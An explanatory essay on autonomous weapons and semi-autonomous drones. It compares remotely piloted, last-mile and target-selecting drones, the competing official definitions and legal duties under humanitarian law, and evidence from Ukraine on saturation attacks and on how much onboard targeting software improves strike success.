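# Autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous drones: the risks that onboard target selection adds

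## How a drone strike works and which steps software can take over

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Many of the weapons in the current debate are drones (uncrewed aircraft, boats or vehicles), but most drones are not autonomous in this sense. With a remotely piloted drone, a person steers and fires over a communications link. A semi-autonomous drone may navigate, track a target and home in on it by itself, but a person selects the target.

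Weapons that select targets without human input existed before computers. A mine explodes when something touches it or comes close, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry to defend against missiles, entered service in 1980 and needs no operator input while it searches, tracks and fires, as Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Armed forces mostly use such guns where there are no civilians, and someone who can intervene watches over them. They laid mines far less carefully, and in 1997 a large majority of states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes close.

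Recognition software now fits on a computer small and cheap enough to lose along with the drone. In Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's radio signals, that computer can finish an attack that a pilot would have had to abandon after losing the signal.

### Drones, links and jamming

The first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that its pilot steers using live video from its camera, is one of the most common strike drones in Ukraine. Crews can turn the same airframe into a bomber, a scout, a radio relay or a flying bomb that destroys itself on impact, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone makers for the study.

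The control link, usually a radio connection, carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. Jamming is radio interference that cuts this link or the drone's satellite navigation. Both sides responded first by replacing the radio with a fibre-optic cable. They then gave drones software that can strike with very little help from a person, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. The software runs on a small onboard computer (CSIS compares one Ukrainian model to a bar of soap), which sometimes comes with its own camera.

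A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Armies often launch many drones at once, but that alone doesn't make them a swarm. In early 2025, CSIS found that swarming in Ukraine was still limited to small experiments.

### One vehicle, three strikes

Armed forces call the sequence from first sighting to final check the kill chain. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the American version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In its example, from April 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about two in the afternoon, a B-1 bomber changed course at 2.48, and by three there was a large crater. People carried out every step quickly, but Saddam Hussein survived.

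A drone strike on a single vehicle can be divided into six steps: search, identification, the decision to attack, approach, impact and assessment. Suppose an armoured troop carrier is standing beside a road some way behind the front.

With a remotely piloted drone, the pilot or the crew of a separate scouting drone searches for targets by watching video. People recognise a shape as an enemy carrier and decide to attack it, and the pilot then steers the drone into the vehicle by hand. Most drones on both sides still needed a pilot to steer them all the way to impact when Breaking Defense (2025) reported on the CSIS study. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put under contract in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, though the share has probably grown since.

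The pilot can call off this attack almost until impact. If a bus pulls up next to the carrier, the pilot sees it and can steer the drone into a field. Operators told CSIS of signal delays of two to three seconds, so the pilot must decide a little before impact. If jamming cuts the link on the way, the drone crashes and the attack usually fails. Afterwards, someone has to check the result by other means, such as a second drone's camera.

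A strike with a semi-autonomous drone begins the same way. The pilot flies it to the area and looks for the carrier, perhaps with help from recognition software. According to CSIS, this software detects an object, classifies it as a vehicle, a person or a structure, and then tracks it. A person still confirms the target, but the software can then take over the flying. When The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated this to CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square closed around a moving truck on the screen, and the onboard computer began flying the drone. This is last-mile autonomy, in which software completes the final approach to a target a person has already designated.

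After that switch, jamming no longer protects the carrier or the bus. While the link holds, the pilot of one widely used system can still adjust the drone's aim slightly. Whether a pilot can also break off the attack depends on the design, and nobody can once the link is gone. Lock-on is therefore the last point at which a person is certain to be able to stop the strike. The loss of control is small, because by then the drone is within sight of its target and the pilot has just looked at it.

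Other weapons divide the work between operator and software in the same way. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in June 2026 that after an operator picks the target and gives the command to engage, its new interceptor drones chase incoming attack drones largely on their own (Outlook India). The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine-learning functions still needed general guidance from an operator.

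With an autonomous weapon, software finds the carrier, and people make their decisions before launch. They decide which class of vehicle to attack, build the target profile (the sensor pattern, such as the image of a vehicle type, that the software treats as a target), set how close a match has to be, and choose an area. After launch, the software searches that area, compares what the sensors pick up with the profile, selects one vehicle and flies the weapon into it. The person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when, as the ICRC adviser Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The commander may never have known that this particular carrier existed. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons and civilian harm, contrasts fixing where and when force will fall with sending out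 a system that applies force to a "what".

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes a working example, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile systems and dives on a match. If the radar falls silent, the Harpy aborts the attack. This software rule can stop an attack after launch, but it responds only to the radar signal, so a bus beside the antenna would not stop the attack.

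Autonomous weapons can still have human supervision. A human is usually said to be "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they can watch and stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. That is much less reassuring for drones than for guns on ships, because supervising a drone requires a communications link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for American legislators, includes places where communications are poor or absent among the expected settings for autonomous weapons. The ability to operate without a link is a large part of why an army would want such a drone.

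| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person, on video | Person, sometimes with recognition software | Software, in an area that people chose |
| Identification | Person | Person confirms; software may suggest | Software, using a profile that people built |
| Decision to attack | Person, for this vehicle | Person, for this vehicle | People approve a class of vehicle; software picks this one |
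| Approach | Person | Software, after lock-on | Software |
| Impact | Person steers to the end | Software steers to the end | Software steers to the end |
| Assessment | Person, by other means | Person, by other means | Person, if anyone is watching |
| Last moment a person can stop it | Seconds before impact, while the link works | Lock-on for certain; later only if link and design allow | Launch, if there is no link; with a link, until shortly before impact if the supervisor has time |

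Real drones do not always fit the table neatly, and software does not take over the steps in any fixed order. According to CSIS, the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, flew part of its route by itself, while the final approach remained mainly manual. None of that autonomy concerns the choice of target. Other drones are hard to place in a single column. Ukraine's defence ministry says that operators fly some of its longer-range drones to a designated map square, where the onboard computer takes over, recognises military equipment and marks a target, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Such a drone is semi-autonomous if a person approves the marked object, but an autonomous weapon if nobody does, even though an operator flies it for the first part of the trip. The ministry, which is describing its own weapons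 in wartime, does not say whether a person approves the target.

### The three duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains all three. They are also customary law, so they bind states that have not joined the treaty.

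Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The troop carrier is an easy case because the ICRC counts tanks and armoured personnel carriers as military objectives by nature. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a hard case, because it is a lawful target only while they are using it, and it looks the same when civilians are using it again.

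Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under this rule even the carrier is no longer an easy case, because whether an attack on it is proportionate may change when the bus arrives, even though the vehicle stays the same.

Under the rule of precautions in attack, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means that keep civilian harm low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

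A pilot can consider all this while looking at the carrier, though they may do it badly. With a semi-autonomous drone, the operator can do so only until lock-on. With an autonomous weapon, it has to be done before anyone knows which vehicle the weapon will strike, and lawyers disagree about the legal consequences. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when the user activates the weapon. In its view, the user must be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, will be lawful, which is realistic only with tight limits on targets, area and duration.

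Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, replies that nobody can complete the verification at activation, because the duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit. The operator may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but someone or something must still check after launch whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van, the example used in the Lieber Institute essay. In a weapon that selects its own targets, only the software can make that check. Sari thinks the law allows this if the operator can predict how the software will perform.

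The two sides disagree less about the facts than about the law. Both accept that the person who activates the weapon cannot assess the specific strike, and neither expects software to weigh military advantage against civilian lives. The Lieber Institute essay says it is widely agreed that current systems cannot make such judgements. Its fallback is a weapon that breaks off whenever it might harm civilians or civilian objects, which would make the weapon less useful and would work only if the weapon detected them. Without a link to an operator or a reliable rule of that kind, the decision to strike does not take the bus into account.

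### Sorting the risks

Much of what people fear from autonomous weapons already applies to piloted drones, shown in the table's first column. A cheap piloted drone can destroy an expensive vehicle. Its pilot can mistake a tractor for a troop carrier on a poor video picture, or attack civilians on purpose. CSIS heard that people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, so even software that only steers lets many more soldiers use them. A person may still choose every target for those drones.

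When software selects the target, no person looks at the particular vehicle before the weapon hits it, and without a link no person can stop the attack after launch. The number of attacks also no longer depends on how many video feeds people can watch. These changes might lead to more mistakes, larger attacks or wars that nobody intended, but each of those outcomes also has causes unrelated to who or what picks the target. One way to separate the risks of target selection by software from those of any cheap drone is to imagine the same drone, at the same price and in the same numbers, with a person choosing each target, and to ask how much of the danger would remain.

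## What separates a semi-autonomous drone from an autonomous weapon

A person chooses the targets of a semi-autonomous drone, while an autonomous weapon finds its own. The two may have the same airframe, camera and explosive. Official definitions distinguish them by what people do before and during an attack. These definitions mostly agree, but small differences in wording matter a good deal for some weapons.

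### Three official definitions

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the directive's current definition of an autonomous weapon, and Sari quotes its separate definition of a semi-autonomous one. The ICRC uses a definition that it says many states share.

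The newest wording comes from the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which a group of government experts has discussed these weapons for about a decade. The treaty's 128 parties agreed on the basic elements of a definition on the night of 4 September 2026, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). Paragraph 25 of the experts' report contains what their chair called a working characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, which is not a treaty rule. Lundgren and Wood quote its central phrase.

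| | What the weapon can do | What no person has to do | Which weapons fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "select and engage targets" once activated | intervene further as its operator | Semi-autonomous weapons, intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator selected |
| ICRC | select and engage one or more targets once activated | intervene | No separate class of semi-autonomous weapons in the definition |
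| CCW expert group | identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a possible result | intervene while operating the system | Weapons used against a "specific group of targets" that people determined themselves |

The exception in the bottom row was not in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from the previous December. That draft specified only that a weapon stays in the category when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. By September the experts had added a sentence that excludes weapons such as fire-and-forget missiles, which a person aims at a specific target and which then steer themselves.

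### What the key words cover

"Select" is the hardest word to interpret in these definitions. Sari points out that no authoritative account exists of what selecting a target involves. In NATO doctrine it is a long process in which staff narrow a pool of candidates until somebody approves a few for attack. When an army sends out a weapon to hunt troop carriers, people have already done much of this narrowing by choosing the type of target and the area to search. If "select" includes all of that, no weapon selects its targets by itself and the definitions apply to almost nothing. If it means only the last step, in which software picks one carrier out of everything in the sensor's view, then the Harpy selects its targets, and so would a drone that hunts vehicles. Sari objects that this narrow reading leaves out what the humans contributed. It does, but their choices applied equally to every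 carrier in the area, so they can't explain why the weapon hit one rather than another.

The CCW experts settled on something close to the narrow reading. Hours before they adopted their report, the chair said for the record that he understood paragraph 25 to mean that a weapon still falls within the characterization if people set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. This comes from an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record.

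The distinction also depends on what "target group" means. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers had identified. Four carriers parked by a road, which an operator has seen on video, would presumably count as a specific group, while "any carrier within five kilometres" would not. In the final week, delegates argued over where to put the word "specific". According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined each one. It feared that "a specific group of targets" would let the system pick individuals out of a broader category. The chair kept his word order and recorded the explanation instead, so the distinction now depends partly on what he said that evening.

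Ireland had a different worry, and I think a better one would be hard to find in the transcript.

Its delegate said that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. For example, if the four carriers drive away and a bus stops in the same place, a person has identified the original group, but nobody has checked what is there now.

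The word "engage" separates weapons from software that helps people plan attacks. Sari describes decision-support systems that give a headquarters assessments and recommendations but apply no force themselves, and he doesn't count them as autonomous weapons. The word also has to refer to physical action. Lundgren and Wood warn that otherwise a propaganda chatbot would count as an autonomous weapon, since it can select people online and "engage" them with messages.

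The phrase "further intervention" in the American definition implies that a person starts the attack. A weapon is autonomous if it can then complete the attack without further human action. A supervisor with a stop button doesn't make it semi-autonomous, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. A drone that can't attack until someone approves the target is not autonomous.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "can" do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what someone intends it to do. A drone would seem to fit both if its software could hunt vehicles but the army's orders let only pilots choose targets. The CCW chair recorded that the experts had considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted it, so their text relies on capability. Both approaches have drawbacks, because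 intentions are easy to declare but hard to check, and a test of capability may cover drones that no one ever uses in autonomous mode.

The word "lethal" is much less useful for distinguishing the two, because almost any drone with an explosive charge can kill. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that many delegations, including Brazil, Norway and New Zealand, thought the word unnecessary because lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it. Lundgren and Wood add that falling debris can kill people even when a weapon attacks only objects.

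### Why the loop is a poor legal category

The Congressional Research Service also calls semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop" and fully autonomous ones "human out of the loop." These terms are useful for describing what an operator is doing at a given moment, but they work poorly as legal categories.

The operator's position can change during a flight. A supervisor who is on the loop is out of it as soon as a jammer cuts the link. If the legal category depended on the operator's position, enemy jamming could change a weapon's category mid-flight.

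An attack has several steps, and a person may be in the loop for one and out of it for the next. With some fire-and-forget missiles, a person chooses the target but nobody can intervene after launch. A sailor supervising a Phalanx gun can stop it while it fires but does not choose any of the objects it shoots at. The American definitions treat the gun as more autonomous than the missile, which is right for determining who picked the target. The missile looks more autonomous only if the test is whether a person can intervene once the weapon has been fired.

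Whether a person is in the loop also does not show who is responsible. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a diplomatic statement, the United States argued that machines are not moral agents and that people remain responsible for their decisions when they use a weapon with autonomous functions. It said its own definitions focus on whether people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets.

### A finer scheme

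Lundgren and Wood think that no single definition of an autonomous weapon can serve every purpose people have for one. They find the American and ICRC wording too broad, since it covers landmines, missile interceptors and, read literally, combat dogs. Stricter definitions are too narrow. Britain's defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood write that the ministry seems to have designed the definition so that it could say this.

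Their alternative starts with a broad category of machine-based weapons that, if they function properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The condition about functioning ensures that the rules still cover broken weapons. They then add whatever details a particular debate needs, mainly the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, whether the system can change its own programming, whether its designers meant it to kill, and whether it targets people or objects. Other details include whether it moves and whether it belongs to a swarm.

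Two weapons in the same legal category can be very different. A Phalanx gun and a vehicle-hunting drone both select and engage targets by themselves. The Phalanx is fixed to a ship and fires mostly at missiles, which have nobody on board, while the drone moves over land where civilians may live, and its targets usually have people inside. A last-mile drone is autonomous only in tracking and approach. Lundgren and Wood consider it much less fraught for a system to track a target that a human has already identified than to find the target itself.

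The scheme is better for describing weapons than for sorting them into categories. It has a slot for "autonomy of level n", but users must supply their own scale. Someone still has to decide which combination of details needs a rule.

### Where the software runs and who picks the target

Whether a drone carries its own recognition software is a separate question from whether recognition software picks the target, though people often merge the two. A drone can have either feature without the other, both, or neither.

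| | A person picks the target | Software picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs on the weapon | A last-mile drone: the pilot marks a truck and the onboard computer flies to it | The Harpy: the munition finds a radar that matches its library |
| Software runs elsewhere | A headquarters computer suggests a vehicle, an officer approves it and a pilot flies the attack | The same computer sends a drone to the vehicle and no one approves it |

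The two headquarters cases are illustrations, but they show that the distinction depends little on hardware. Removing the officer's approval turns a planning aid into part of an autonomous weapon, even though the machines stay the same. The American definition covers this case because the directive defines an operator as a person, so a distant computer that picks the target does not count as one. The CCW wording should cover it too, because it includes weapons and technological components that work together. New Zealand told the other delegations that this joint operation was the important point.

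Where the software runs also matters, because a drone that takes its instructions from a distant computer depends on a link, and cutting the link may stop the attack. Sari expects a headquarters to have far more processing power than a weapon can carry, so the software on the weapon will probably handle only simple tasks, such as matching an object to a profile. Onboard software removes the need for a link, which reduces human control much less in a last-mile drone than in one whose software also picks the target.

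### Hard cases

A landmine contains no computer, yet no person picks its victim. Lundgren and Wood accept that the broad definitions include it. It is doubtful that a mine "selects" anything in the ordinary sense of the word, since it goes off when triggered, without comparing alternatives. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) treats anti-personnel mines as a specific case. Mines belong on the autonomous side of the line if the question is who chose the victim, but treating them separately seems sensible because they stay where someone put them and states have made separate rules for them.

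A homing missile is semi-autonomous if a pilot chose the aircraft it follows, however sophisticated its steering. Missiles that home in on radar signals are harder to classify. Lundgren and Wood list them among the older weapons that fit the broad definition of an autonomous weapon. A more exact test is how the crew used the missile. If they fired it at one radar they had located, a person picked the target, but if they fired it towards an area in case a radar switched on, they specified only the kind of target.

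The Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon under the American and ICRC definitions, whether or not a human supervises it. It probably meets the CCW wording as well, because its shells can kill someone. Few people worry about it, which shows that the term "autonomous weapon" is not a measure of danger.

The Harpy is a clearer case of an autonomous weapon because its crew can launch it without first locating a radar. It matches signals to a stored library, which doesn't require recent advances in AI.

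A drone that loses its lock is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a pilot marks a troop carrier, the carrier passes behind some trees, and the drone hits another vehicle on the far side. If the software was still set to follow the original carrier and confused it with another vehicle, a semi-autonomous drone made a tracking error. But if its designers programmed it to look for any similar vehicle after losing the first, the drone acted as an autonomous weapon from the moment it began the new search, because the pilot's choice no longer governed the attack. Wreckage and video might look identical in both cases, so an investigator would need to know what the software does after it loses a target.

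A drone that receives only an area and an object type is easier to classify. All three definitions count it as an autonomous weapon if nobody has to approve the match before it attacks. Choosing a very small area and a very distinctive type of vehicle may make the attack much safer, but the operators still have not chosen the particular vehicle to be attacked.

### Is the line too blurred to matter?

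There is a decent case for abandoning the distinction between semi-autonomous drones and autonomous weapons. Target selection happens in stages, and people take part in most of them. A drone may have both a piloted and an autonomous mode, and outsiders can't see which one its crew used. Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a sliding scale and quote an older ICRC report that found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. After more than ten years of talks, Tan (2026) still complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. The category also includes the Phalanx but excludes a piloted drone whose operator approves every suggestion without looking. If the aim is to prevent harm, it might be better to regulate areas, targets and error rates directly.

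Autonomy in weapons may come in degrees, but the question of whether a person picked out the vehicle hit in an attack usually has an answer. That answer has legal consequences. Sari argues that an operator who has chosen a particular target must verify before launch that it is lawful. If the operator has chosen only a category of target, part of that check can't be completed until the weapon finds something. This difference remains despite borderline cases such as the lost lock.

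The point about the inattentive operator is harder to answer. Someone who approves a target without looking has picked it only in a formal sense, and a definition based on who selects the target treats that approval the same as a careful one. This is a reason to also ask how well the decision was made, but who selects the target still matters. An operator who barely looks could be told to look properly, while with an autonomous weapon nobody is in a position to look at the particular target.

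Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) comes close to a usable test when it singles out attacks whose planners do not fix specific times and places for the use of force. For drones, the test can be put in terms of the object:

**Before the weapon committed itself to the object it attacked, had a person picked out that particular object, or had people only described the kind of object to attack?**

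A drone is semi-autonomous in an attack if a person picked out the target, and an autonomous weapon if people supplied only a description and the software found the match. Approving a match counts as picking out the target, but having a chance to veto it does not. A group counts as picked out only if a person identified its actual members, and that choice does not extend to another vehicle that the software finds later. For a drone that no one has used yet, the test applies to each of its modes separately.

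## Why mass attacks on expensive platforms create demand for autonomous drones

Cheap drones are most effective in large numbers, and their radio links often fail. A common argument for autonomous drones builds on these two facts in four steps:

1. Costly platforms, such as warships and bombers, are vulnerable to large numbers of cheap drones.
2. A large attack needs more pilots and radio links than an army has.
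3. Jamming cuts many of the links that remain.
4. Drones must therefore decide for themselves.

The first three steps hold up fairly well, but "decide" in the last one could refer to the final approach or to the choice of target. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to buy drones that can finish an attack alone, but it only gives them a reason to let software pick the target under certain conditions.

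### How numbers overwhelm a defence

Saturation means attacking with more weapons than a defence can engage in the time available. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warship has time to engage C = 20 incoming drones and destroys each one it engages with probability p = 0.9. If N drones arrive together, the average number that get through (the leakers) is

leakers = N − p × min(N, C)

Here min(N, C) is the smaller of N and C, since the ship cannot engage more drones than arrive or more than it has time for.

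| Drones arriving together | Shot down on average | Leakers on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 40 | 18 | 22 |
| 60 | 18 | 42 |

One in ten drones gets through until the attack reaches the ship's limit, after which every additional drone does. If the limit is 20 drones, tripling the attack from 20 to 60 gets 21 times as many through, 42 instead of 2.

This works only if the drones arrive together. If the same 60 came in three groups of 20, and the crew could recover fully between groups, about 6 would get through instead of 42. The attacker therefore has to control 60 drones at once, which is much harder than flying 60 over a week.

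The model leaves out a lot. Escort ships would raise the limit, and a weapon that gets through can still miss, or hit a large hull and do little damage. But a large enough attack can overwhelm any defence with a fixed limit.

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the attacker spends with what the defender spends or loses. To continue the illustration with round, invented prices, suppose a drone costs $50,000, an interceptor missile $1 million and the ship $1 billion. The 60 drones cost $3 million, while the ship fires $20 million worth of interceptors at them. Even without counting the interceptors, the attacker comes out ahead on average if the attack has more than a 0.3% chance of destroying the ship. The captain should still fire, because $20 million is far less than the ship is worth. During the attack, the number of drones the ship can engage matters more than the price of interceptors,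 which becomes more important over a long campaign.

The small drones used on land are far cheaper than this. *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), published on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's commentary site, gives US$150 as the price of The Fourth Law's cheapest last-mile module. The company claims that its modules add 10% to the cost of a drone, according to Resilience Media's *The Fourth Law*. These figures imply that the drone costs roughly $1,500. The cost comparison is the same whether a person or a computer steers the drone.

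### What piloted drones have already destroyed

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at airbases deep inside Russia with FPV drones that it had smuggled into the country. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, reports that the SBU planned the operation for 18 months and, by Ukraine's count, brought 117 drones. The SBU aimed at five bases, but the attack on one failed when munitions exploded on the way there.

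The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine struck fewer Russian bombers during Operation Spiderweb than estimated* reports the SBU's damage claims. Two American officials gave about half the Ukrainian figure in Reuters' *Ukraine damaged fewer Russian warplanes in drone attack than claimed*, while a senior NATO official gave a figure close to Ukraine's in Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025). Janes made its own count by matching videos of the attack to aircraft in satellite images.

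| Who made the estimate | Where it appeared | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBU | The Kyiv Independent | 41 | A "significant number" beyond repair |
| NATO official | Meduza | 40 | At least 10–13 |
| US officials | Reuters | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Janes | Janes | 14, possibly 22 | 12 |

The outside estimates nearly agree on how many aircraft were destroyed but differ on how many were only damaged, which is harder to recognise in a satellite image.

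Even on the lower counts of aircraft, Russia lost far more than Ukraine spent. The SBU put the damage at about $7 billion, or roughly $170 million for each of the 41 aircraft it claimed. At that value, the 12 aircraft in the Janes count would be worth about $2 billion, which is probably too high because one was a transport plane. At $1,500 each, 117 drones would cost less than $200,000. That excludes the SBU's 18 months of work, but even if the whole operation had cost $50 million, Russia would have lost about 40 times as much.

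People seem to have done most of the skilled flying. Janes infers from released footage that the drones could fly to set points automatically, and that remote pilots, perhaps in Ukraine, then took over and steered them into particular aircraft. The SBU says some drones lost their signal and continued with "artificial intelligence along a preplanned route" towards a designated target. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* says only that AI tools probably assisted.

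Dignitas Ukraine, a volunteer group that supports military robotics, gives software a much larger role, saying that hundreds of drones locked on to bombers by their shape. But the official count was 117 drones, and the group raises money for military robots, so its version deserves less weight. In the SBU's version, people had designated the targets, and the software was a backup in case the link was lost.

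Ukraine's sea drones also suggest that mass attacks on expensive platforms create demand for autonomy, though the evidence is thinner. Dignitas Ukraine lists the sea drones that attacked Russian ships in the Black Sea among the systems that suffered from jamming and lost signals. These problems would matter much less if the drones needed no operator. The Strategist credits naval drones with helping Ukraine to enforce a blockade. The same article describes sea drones that lie in wait and then strike autonomously as something Ukrainian planners hope to have in the near future. Neither source counts the ships damaged, so they are better evidence of how people controlled the drones than of how much the drones achieved.

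The 2026 Iran war is harder to use as evidence. After the United States and Israel began operations against Iran in late February, Iran struck at least 20 American bases, according to satellite images that BBC Verify analysed. IBTimes UK's *How Did Iran Hit 20 US Bases and Destroy Dozens of Jets?* (2026) reports dozens of aircraft destroyed or damaged and losses in the billions of dollars. IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage* gives a lower sum for the bases, but reports that the damage was significantly more widespread than Washington had publicly acknowledged. These totals cover all kinds of Iranian strikes, so they show that expensive aircraft on the ground are vulnerable, but not how much of the damage drones did, or who or what guided the drones.

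In December 2024 Ukraine also attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, without infantry. People operated all the robots and drones remotely, according to CSIS.

These cases support the first step of the argument but count against the last, because cheap drones with human pilots and working links have already destroyed some of Russia's most expensive aircraft. A supporter of autonomy can fairly reply that Spiderweb surprised an enemy who had left bombers in the open, and that the next attacker will face jamming. The SBU evidently shared this concern, since it had prepared its drones for a lost signal.

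### Where pilots and links run short

Over a whole campaign, armies have found more pilots than the argument suggests, and one pilot can fly many drones, one after another. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, attributes 70–80% of casualties on both sides to drones, but only a tiny share of the drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance.

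Skilled pilots are scarce, and Dignitas Ukraine says training cannot keep up with what the front needs. FPV drones are difficult to steer by hand. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap models typically succeed only 10–15% of the time. Very good pilots manage 30–50%. Russia also has far more soldiers than Ukraine, which gives Ukraine a strong reason to make each of its own as effective as possible.

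Last-mile software eases the pilot shortage without selecting targets. CSIS estimates that it cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. If that is right, the same pilots can attack several times as many targets. But saturation requires drones to arrive simultaneously, and the software does not enable one pilot to handle 60 video feeds at once.

Radio links fail when hills or buildings block the signal, or when jammers interfere with it. Russian units use small jammers that protect a few hundred metres around a valuable object, and powerful equipment that covers a much larger area. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers also often disrupt Ukrainian drones.

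If a jammer covers only a small area, the pilot can see the target and lock on from outside that area, and last-mile software can fly the rest of the way. The Fourth Law's drone takes control for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A jammer that covers a wide area may cut the link before anyone has seen a target, leaving the software with nothing to lock on to.

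Even when a drone loses its link to the pilot, it does not have to pick its own target. One widely used Ukrainian system can hold its course through a jammed zone until the pilot regains control. Long-range drones follow planned routes to refineries and airfields that people selected long before take-off. Software has to choose the target only if the link stays down and nobody could have specified the target or its location in advance.

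### How much last-mile autonomy improves the odds

The most quoted figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises success rates from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS interviewed both soldiers and companies that sell such systems, and several of each agreed on the numbers. But they were describing experience at the front, and nobody had tested the same pilots against similar targets, under the same jamming, with and without the software.

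CSIS says the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is cautious, since its own ranges imply a gain of 3.5 to 8 times. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. If very good pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time and the software brings everyone to 70–80%, those pilots improve by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

Other numbers come from the manufacturer. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his products, but called the results preliminary. Resilience Media reports the company's broader claim of two to four times more successful missions. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* had earlier given the 80% figure as a projection of what new drones could achieve "if successful".

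Azhnyuk's hopes for autonomy in general are larger and vaguer. He told The Kyiv Independent that it could multiply Ukraine's FPV force by 100, and NPR that it could make an army 10,000 times more effective. No one has measured a gain close to either figure.

A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. The Strategist reports that several manufacturers rushed targeting systems to the front that did not work well. Azhnyuk himself wants standard benchmarks for drones in battle, which is reasonable and implies that buyers cannot yet compare products properly.

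The weapons armies adopt may be better evidence than any of the percentages. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, recalls a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025 disillusioned with FPV drones, which were easy to jam. Since then, AI guidance has spread to large numbers of FPV drones and, in 2026, to mid-range drones that attack Russian supply convoys far behind the front. Dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's drone. Soldiers probably wouldn't keep choosing the software if it made no difference, but its popularity doesn't show whether the right multiple is two or five.

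### Other ways around jamming and the pilot shortage

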